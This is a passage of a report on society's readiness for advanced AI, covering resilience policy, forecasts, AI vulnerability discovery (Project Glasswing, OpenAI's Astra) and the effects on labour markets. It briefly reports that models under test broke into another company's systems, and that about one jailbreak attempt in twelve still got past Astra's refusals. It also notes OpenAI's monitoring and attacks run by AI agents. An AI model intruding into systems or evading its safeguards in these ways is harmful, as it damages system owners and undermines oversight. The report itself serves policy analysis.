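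The framework does not yet cover loss of control to AI systems, one of the few harms that society could not correct afterwards. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but thought researchers had not defined the danger well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it.

### Defences that few people have tested

A country may have many defences without knowing whether they work against AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage.

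Their examples follow the course of a disaster. Before a biological attack, companies that sell synthetic DNA can flag dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. During an outbreak, health services can trace contacts and quarantine people, and stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics help them recover. Governments can then strengthen international rules to make another attack harder. For a cyberattack, the equivalent steps include requiring a second proof of identity at login, disconnecting infected machines from the network, and rebuilding systems from offline backups.

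These measures all come from experience with dangers that did not involve AI. That is a reasonable place to start, because a virus designed with AI's help still spreads from person to person, and quarantine should still slow it. Other defences may work less well against AI. Teaching people to distrust badly written emails helps little when a model writes the emails. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence for or against most of the measures.

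An organisation with good defences can also be disrupted because another organisation has bad ones, which scoring each separately would miss. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital that has secured all its own software may have to send patients away if attackers shut down the local water company.

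Funding labelled as being for AI resilience is small. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, awarded up to £4 million for projects to protect societal systems, in grants of up to £200,000 each. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI worldwide in 2024, or more than £4 million every hour and a half. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because vaccine stockpiles and ordinary security budgets also protect people from AI-enabled attacks and aren't counted in the £4 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has pledged much more, $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that money covers.

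Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the shortage to incentives. A water company that protects its pumps pays the whole bill, while hospitals, households and other businesses share the benefit. AI developers bear only some of the cost of the risks they create. Governments could change these incentives with tax credits, public purchasing or liability rules, though someone would still have to work out which defences are worth funding.

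Governments may start to get better information about AI incidents. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have signed a European Union code of practice that commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge how this would affect resilience. Gandhi and colleagues found no documented use of AI incident databases by the Australian government, so reports of failures may not reach all the officials who could learn from them.

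### Civil servants who use AI without rules

Governments also have to manage their own use of AI. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* reports, from a survey of 60 economies, that officials often use AI informally and for individual tasks. The survey found innovation in countries at every income level, along with poor data, missing skills, old computer systems and weak oversight. Staff were getting access to AI faster than their governments issued guidance on it, a problem the World Bank calls "shadow AI".

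A readiness index that counts official strategies and projects would probably miss much of the unofficial use of AI. Clerks in a ministry with no AI programme may still paste confidential files into a chatbot, much as doctors adopted ChatGPT before their hospitals had rules for it. So low official adoption is weak evidence that a poor country is little exposed to AI's failures.

Poorer countries also have weaknesses that no AI policy could quickly remove. Gandhi and colleagues' vulnerability indicators include income per person, the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, and tax revenue as a share of the economy. A country that does badly on all of them will struggle to pay for emergency services or spare medicines, even with a good AI strategy. But it may get more from the same money, because a basic disease-detection network would help against ordinary outbreaks as well as engineered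 ones. A health ministry could therefore justify building one without any forecast about AI.

Bengio and colleagues warn that a measure that works in one place may work badly in another, because languages, incomes and institutions differ. They cite a World Economic Forum survey on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, in which people's sense of their own preparedness varied widely by region. The survey covered 409 people in 57 countries, or about seven per country, which is too few to show how prepared any one country is.

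### Do people see what is coming?

Voters are unlikely to demand preparations for something they do not expect. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to American adults and to staff at Anthropic, which published the report. They chose the staff to show what the people closest to the technology expect. They asked both groups when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use it. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do today, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

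Park (2026), in a Korean summary of the report, explains that the samples differ in ways that affect the comparison. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 through an opt-in online panel, which excluded people without internet access. Anthropic polled its staff internally and received 1,334 responses. The adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out, and counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same question in September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

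Anthropic's staff are not neutral judges. They earn their living from AI, many of them presumably joined because they expected a lot from it, and fast progress would make their employer more valuable. They also use very capable models every day. Among staff, 59% said AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at work. Staff may know better what AI can do, or their work may suit it unusually well.

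Sacher and colleagues also found that the groups had different expectations for their own jobs. Only 5% of US workers thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, while most of the staff thought it could handle that much of theirs. The average worker expected it to handle 28%, and someone who expects that has little reason to prepare for losing their whole job.

Americans worry about AI. In a survey of 51,993 people that Anthropic conducted in late 2025, 64% feared that AI would cost jobs and 48% hoped it would cure serious diseases, The Decoder reported. A year later, sentiment was still more negative than positive. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a score of 42 out of 100 on a sentiment index based on more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to add jobs. AI experts are much more positive. In an interview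 with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a "night and day" gap between them and the public. Experts may well expect larger changes than the public does but fear them less.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll from May 2026 in which 50% of American adults were not confident that most people would use AI appropriately and effectively. Only 15% were confident. Among users, 39% said they were coming to depend on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Weekly use still rose from 52% of adults in early 2025 to 65%.

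Rainie and Anderson also gathered the views of technologists, policymakers and scholars for an April 2026 report, and these experts stressed that institutions urgently need to change if individuals are to keep control over their lives. That seems right, since a person can check a chatbot's answers but can't stockpile vaccines for a city. All of these surveys concern Americans, so they don't show what people in Lagos or Manila expect.

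### The record of AI forecasts

Governments that want to prepare early have to rely on forecasts, and most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd, who writes about advanced AI, made some of the forecasts himself for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

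| What they forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
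| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | More than 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. In December 2024, the median researcher thought AI was about three decades from solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million reward. Less than two years later, AI appears to have solved one. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

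Todd says he erred partly because he had not fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in a year and adds two points a year expects 10% after three more years. If the score keeps doubling every year, it reaches 32%. Todd also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends.

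This record is limited evidence that forecasters are always too slow, because Todd graded his own forecasts and most of the misses have the same cause, a trend that was faster than expected. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, so an official who mainly followed economic forecasts would have felt well informed. But the mistaken forecasts of AI's abilities matter more for planning against misuse.

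Other forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* described extremely rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that actual progress was about 65% as fast, a figure they later raised to 75%. At those speeds, a development that the scenario placed a year away would take 16 to 18 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at about $65 billion.

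Governments can plan around a forecast that is wrong by six months far more easily than one that is wrong by decades. If a health ministry times a two-year programme to finish when experts expect a dangerous AI capability, and the capability arrives a year early, half the work will be unfinished. The ministry would do better to plan for a range of dates and complete the most valuable protections first.

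AI may improve the forecasts themselves. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Preparing for AI often requires conditional forecasts, such as how much the risk of a successful attack would fall if a government paid every hospital to replace its old software. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are also hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

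## How ready was the world for AI that finds software flaws?

Cybersecurity in 2026 is the clearest test so far of whether society can cope with a sudden jump in what AI can do. Anthropic, and later OpenAI, saw that their newest models could find and exploit software flaws about as well as the best human experts. Both companies planned to give defenders this ability before anyone else. Attacks using AI still rose in the autumn, but most were not the kind the companies had been preparing for.

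A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker break in, steal data or shut a system down. The software's maintainers fix the mistake with a patch, which protects a hospital or a bank only after someone there installs it. Some serious vulnerabilities have gone unnoticed in popular programs for years because, until recently, very few people had the skill to find them.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

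On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and, unusually, said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video program that many other programs rely on, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

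Anthropic has reason to exaggerate what its own product can do, but some outside results support its claims. Its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.

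Anthropic presumably picked its best examples. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recalls a less impressive example from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

The jump in ability followed a public warning. In December 2025, OpenAI said its coming models might reach "high" cyber capability, one level below the top of its scale, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). One of its models had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August, and a newer one scored 76% in November. By February, OpenAI was treating a released model as "high". A security team that read the December warning had four months to prepare for Mythos, but could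 learn little from the word "high" about what to prepare for.

### Access for defenders first

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. A bank's security team and a thief might ask the model almost the same question about the bank's software, so a filter strict enough to stop the thief would often stop the bank too. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It also expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, so keeping Mythos Preview private could only postpone the danger. Through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, Anthropic tried to use the adaptation buffer, the time before the capability became cheap and widespread.

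Eleven other organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The two sums are not really comparable, because a credit costs Anthropic only what it spends on running the model. The credits also went largely on finding flaws at first, while the $4 million could be spent by the people who fix them.

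Companies in the programme searched their own code and repaired what they found. Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, needed a slower procedure. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Six outside security firms then tried to reproduce the findings and judged how serious they were, and the maintainers received private reports on the flaws that were real. Anthropic followed the software industry's custom of waiting 90 days after discovering a vulnerability before publishing it, so that users have time to update.

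Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. One bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Anthropic announced on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many came from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. In October it opened a wider scheme in which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access. But it still restricted its newest Mythos models to organisations it had vetted.

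### Repair fell behind discovery

Finding vulnerabilities turned out to be easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Much of the 90-day period remained, and maintainers may have made some repairs without announcing them. But they told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, partly because other people were flooding them with poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

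Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what its Claude models have found in open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude flagged a possible vulnerability | 37,966 |
| An outside firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The firm judged it real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

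Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without an outside check, so not every stage is a subset of the one before. Still, maintainers had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities in those reports, and less than 2% of everything the models had flagged.

The backlog was also growing. Around the start of September, Garrity found that Anthropic's totals stood at 26,153 possible vulnerabilities and 421 patches. Over the next two months, Claude flagged another 11,813 and maintainers patched 208. That is about one patch for every 57 new findings, although many of the findings may prove trivial or false.

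Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, doubts some of Anthropic's numbers. When the headline count was 421 patches, he could find only 202 in the detailed ledger behind it. He also found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same findings that highly. The security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the May report in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he welcomed the number of flaws found but also thought there was "something fishy about the data".

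If many of the flaws are minor, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but it wastes more of the maintainers' time, because a volunteer has to study a report to learn that the flaw is minor. Delay also gives attackers time to find the flaws themselves. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same flaws independently.

Large companies repaired their software much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a tool that runs on one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were faster mostly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. One Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities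 in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). So Anthropic's 629 patches are only a small part of the repairs made in 2026. None of these figures show how many users installed the patches.

### OpenAI's "critical" model

OpenAI reached a similar point on August 7, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only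 a general goal.

OpenAI published this quickly, a day after reaching the conclusion, but some people thought it was still late. In July, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models already seemed to be critical, after models under test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI maintains that Astra had no part in that incident. Outsiders could not easily settle the disagreement, because OpenAI held most of the evidence.

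The company then stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one stage of its newest models' training for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also greatly expanded its automatic monitoring, which needed roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. The large run restarted on 28 August.

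By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a test where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model, although OpenAI has further filters behind it.

OpenAI judged these protections good enough for a release. Anthropic had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI planned to hold back only Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, which it would give first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. This lets ordinary customers use the model for everything else, but it also makes public safety depend much more on the filters.

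### Testing by the US government

The US government's main response was to ask for earlier access to new models. On 5 May, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see what a model could do. The agreements followed growing alarm in Washington, including about Mythos. But officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

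President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and set up a voluntary scheme. Agencies had to design a classified test of cyber capability, and then a framework through which developers could give the government up to 30 days' early access to the most capable models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order's defensive measures include a national clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and more AI defence tools for state and local authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

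The leading AI companies agreed to the finished framework at the White House on 4 August. The administration does not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework applies to closed models and appears to leave out open-weight ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street also objected, fearing a licensing system run in secret.

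Thirty days is probably enough time to measure what a model can do and to warn power station operators. It is too short to fix many flaws, because the software industry usually allows 90 days to fix a single one. The apparent gap for open-weight models looks more serious, because attackers soon began using them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of the year, the surge in attacks that officials feared did not come. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still saw no increase in exploitation to match the number of vulnerabilities being discovered. But on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

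These statements may conflict less than they seem to. Organisations can take weeks to discover and report an attack, so officials in September would have seen little of the rise. The NCSC was also describing attacks on familiar weaknesses, not a flood of newly discovered vulnerabilities. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were using AI agents to look for these weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more persistently than a person could. They ran the agents on cheap open models or on commercial models, using illegally resold access.

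The NCSC had fairly direct evidence linking the attacks to AI, because organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving AI-run hacking tools. But the agency did not say how many incidents there were, so the size of the rise is unclear.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, describes AI-driven campaigns against several critical sectors since at least October. (Under a presidential order, the FBI now writes "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence.) The warning draws on reports to the FBI and on its own investigations. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that it names neither the culprits nor the agencies attacked. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had separately responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI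 tools. Several American agencies and Microsoft also had large computer outages that autumn, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

British and American officials therefore have good reason to say that attackers used AI. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the attacks would have failed, or never started, without it.

### What the head start achieved

The head start was shorter than Anthropic had hoped. In June, it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Judging by OpenAI's description, its Astra model had probably reached that level by August, four months after the Mythos announcement. OpenAI also restricted the model's most dangerous abilities, so defenders kept some of their advantage.

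In those months the makers of the world's most widely used software fixed flaws at a record rate, including some that were decades old. This is an achievement even if most of the open-source backlog remains, because one patch to an operating system can protect millions of computers. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because other developers' models were also finding vulnerabilities. The publicity around Mythos also led many companies outside the programme to check their code with models that anyone could buy.

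It's much harder to say how many attacks the programme prevented. The NCSC saw no new vulnerabilities in the AI-driven attacks it described, which could mean that defenders had fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers didn't need new flaws because so many old ones still worked.

If Anthropic had simply put Mythos Preview on sale in April, attackers and defenders would have started searching for flaws in the same week, and the attackers would probably have done better at first. A criminal needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to wait about two weeks for each serious patch and then persuade everyone to install it. The safeguards that might have stopped the criminal did not exist. The NCSC's Dave Chismon has argued that AI favours attackers in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

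If Anthropic had instead kept the model and told nobody, the flaws would have stayed in place until a less cautious developer or a foreign intelligence service had a model that could find them. Giving defenders access first looks better than either alternative.

But the attacks that came in the autumn would probably have happened in all three cases, because they depended on cheap open models and old weaknesses, which restricting Mythos Preview did not affect.

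### Who was left out

After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools, so the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

The first members were mainly large technology companies because Anthropic chose members whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small clinic doesn't write its own operating system, so it gains more if Microsoft has the model than if the clinic does. But a clinic with no technical staff may not install Microsoft's patch for months. Until it does, publishing the patch may put it in more danger, because attackers can then learn that the flaw exists.

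Poorer countries were in much the same position. They use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else, so they benefit from the repairs if they can keep their computers up to date. But the programme had members in little more than 15 countries, and a ministry elsewhere that relies on locally written software could not have used Mythos Preview to check it. Membership was also less secure than it looked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that US export controls made a later model, Mythos 5, unavailable for a time. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations.

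The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. This is reassuring for an organisation with a competent security team, but many others were poorly prepared because they had not followed advice that was years old. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

Good practice may protect people less well in future. The autumn's AI-driven attacks were fairly easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later tools could be stealthier. If open-weight models stay within a year of the best closed ones at hacking, anyone may be able to download something like Mythos Preview by April 2027. Even careful organisations would then face attacks through flaws that nobody has patched, and thousands of the findings on Anthropic's list have still not been checked.

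## How ready are workers and income support for rapid automation?

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if earlier growth had continued. Most of the gap comes from workers "not being hired in the first place" rather than from layoffs, according to the researchers quoted in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

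If that explanation is right, it's a problem for income support, because unemployment insurance and most retraining schemes are meant for people who had a job and lost it.

### How the researchers counted the missing jobs

The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to 2026. If that trend had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million, which is 4.5% fewer.

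The trend line can't isolate AI's effect, because the gap reflects everything that has changed for office workers since 2019. Any cause that held growth about two thirds of a percentage point a year below the old trend would have produced a gap of roughly the same size. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. This bears more directly on AI and is suggestive, but some of those industries, such as software, had also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic.

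The overall labour market looks healthy. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year and thinks a wave of AI layoffs is only delayed.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

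*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that AI is already hurting some workers. It uses payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

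Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers were hiring fewer young workers, but young workers weren't losing their jobs more often, and pay in the exposed jobs did not fall. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this, and their own checks justify that caution. In their occupation-level comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changed this estimate, but controlling for the share of workers with degrees cut it to 9 points. With all their main controls, it was 8 points and too imprecise to rule out zero. The education result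 is hard to interpret because graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at what they learned in college.

In *Graduating Into Disruption*, US Census Bureau researchers Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) worked out which jobs the graduates of each college major usually took, and how exposed those jobs were. According to the bureau's summary, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates of the most exposed majors, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

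The most serious challenge to blaming AI is that conditions in exposed jobs began to worsen months before ChatGPT came out. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in each group of occupations. In exposed occupations, the risk began rising in early 2022 and then levelled off, closely tracking interest rates. Once they allowed for the rate rises, exposure to AI after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. They also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, a decline that also began before ChatGPT.

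So ChatGPT's release is a poor dividing line between a labour market without AI and one with it. But higher interest rates may have started the decline and AI may since have deepened it. The unemployment records end in October 2025 and the job-start dates in December 2024, so they miss most of the period when the ADP gap for young workers widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Interest rates had peaked long before then, and they don't easily explain why the losses are worst where AI replaces tasks. AI is probably contributing by now, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

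Broader studies mostly find little effect on workers. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* found no measurable effect on earnings or hours in Denmark by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out any effect larger than 2%. Employers had reorganised tasks, and some workers who adopted chatbots had moved into better-paid occupations. But AI could do far less then than it can now. More recently, in October 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

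These results don't rule out a problem for beginners, who are too few to move a national average much. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Freelancers may also be among the first affected. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

### What unemployment insurance can absorb

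In most American states, unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's old wage for up to 26 weeks, though some states stop it much sooner. In recent years fewer than a third of unemployed Americans have typically received it at any one time. The rest include people who have used up their benefits, never applied, left their last job voluntarily or hadn't worked long enough to qualify. New graduates may not qualify either, as Frank and colleagues note. Unemployment insurance therefore misses many of the people who evidence suggests are affected by AI.

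Unemployment insurance could do more in an ordinary recession, because Congress can extend it. According to Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for US policy, longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work, and they helped families keep up essential spending. The framework also describes how hard it was to deliver the money. A programme dating from 1970 is supposed to extend benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it often starts late, so Congress has had to pass emergency extensions as well. In the pandemic, many states relied on old software that could not handle the volume of claims. They took months to carry out the extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

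A fast shock from AI would test the same unemployment benefits system. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so if unemployment rose from 5% to 10%, about 8.5 million more people would be out of work. Unemployment reached about 10% in 2009, as Gizmodo notes, and nearly 15% in April 2020, according to official figures. The system got through both crises with emergency laws, and the jobs eventually came back. If AI permanently reduced the demand for some kinds of work, extending benefits would only delay when they ran out. Research that Anthropic cites shows that households cut their spending sharply when that happens.

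Many countries have less to build on. Only 52% of the world's people are covered by any social protection scheme.

### Retraining and education

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, is America's longest experience of retraining people after an economic shock. It offered training and longer income support until Congress let it lapse in 2022. Its results are disputed. In a 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor, Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet found that participants were still earning less than similar displaced workers four years later. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared applicants whose cases happened to go to strict or lenient officials, and found that those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years.

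Hyman's comparison is probably the fairer one, since people who sign up for retraining may already have worse prospects. But even his result is not very reassuring about a fast shock, because trainees lose earnings at first and take years to make up the loss.

Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed, but finds significant income gains from newer, shorter courses that train people for particular employers or industries. These courses work when the employers are hiring, so even good ones would lead to fewer jobs if AI weakened hiring in many industries at once.

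McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million (range 6 to 16 million) American workers in declining occupations may need a new kind of job over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could switch with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Many of them are in healthcare, construction and management, while most of the shrinking jobs are low-paid ones in offices, shops and transport.

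Spread evenly over ten years, 11 million moves is 1.1 million a year, which a labour market of this size could perhaps manage. Over three years, it would be 3.7 million a year, and training colleges, licensing boards and benefit offices would have to handle more than three times as many people each year. An office clerk who wants to become a nurse needs years of study, but unemployment insurance will support her for about six months.

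Education responds even more slowly, since a student who starts a four-year degree now will graduate around 2030. Still, there's little evidence so far that students should avoid subjects in which AI is strong. Frank and colleagues used millions of university syllabuses to work out how much of each graduate's education overlapped with what language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more overlap found their first jobs faster, and were better paid when they entered occupations highly exposed to AI. But this finding reflects the models of 2023 and 2024, so it is weak guidance for students graduating in 2030.

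### What Anthropic has proposed

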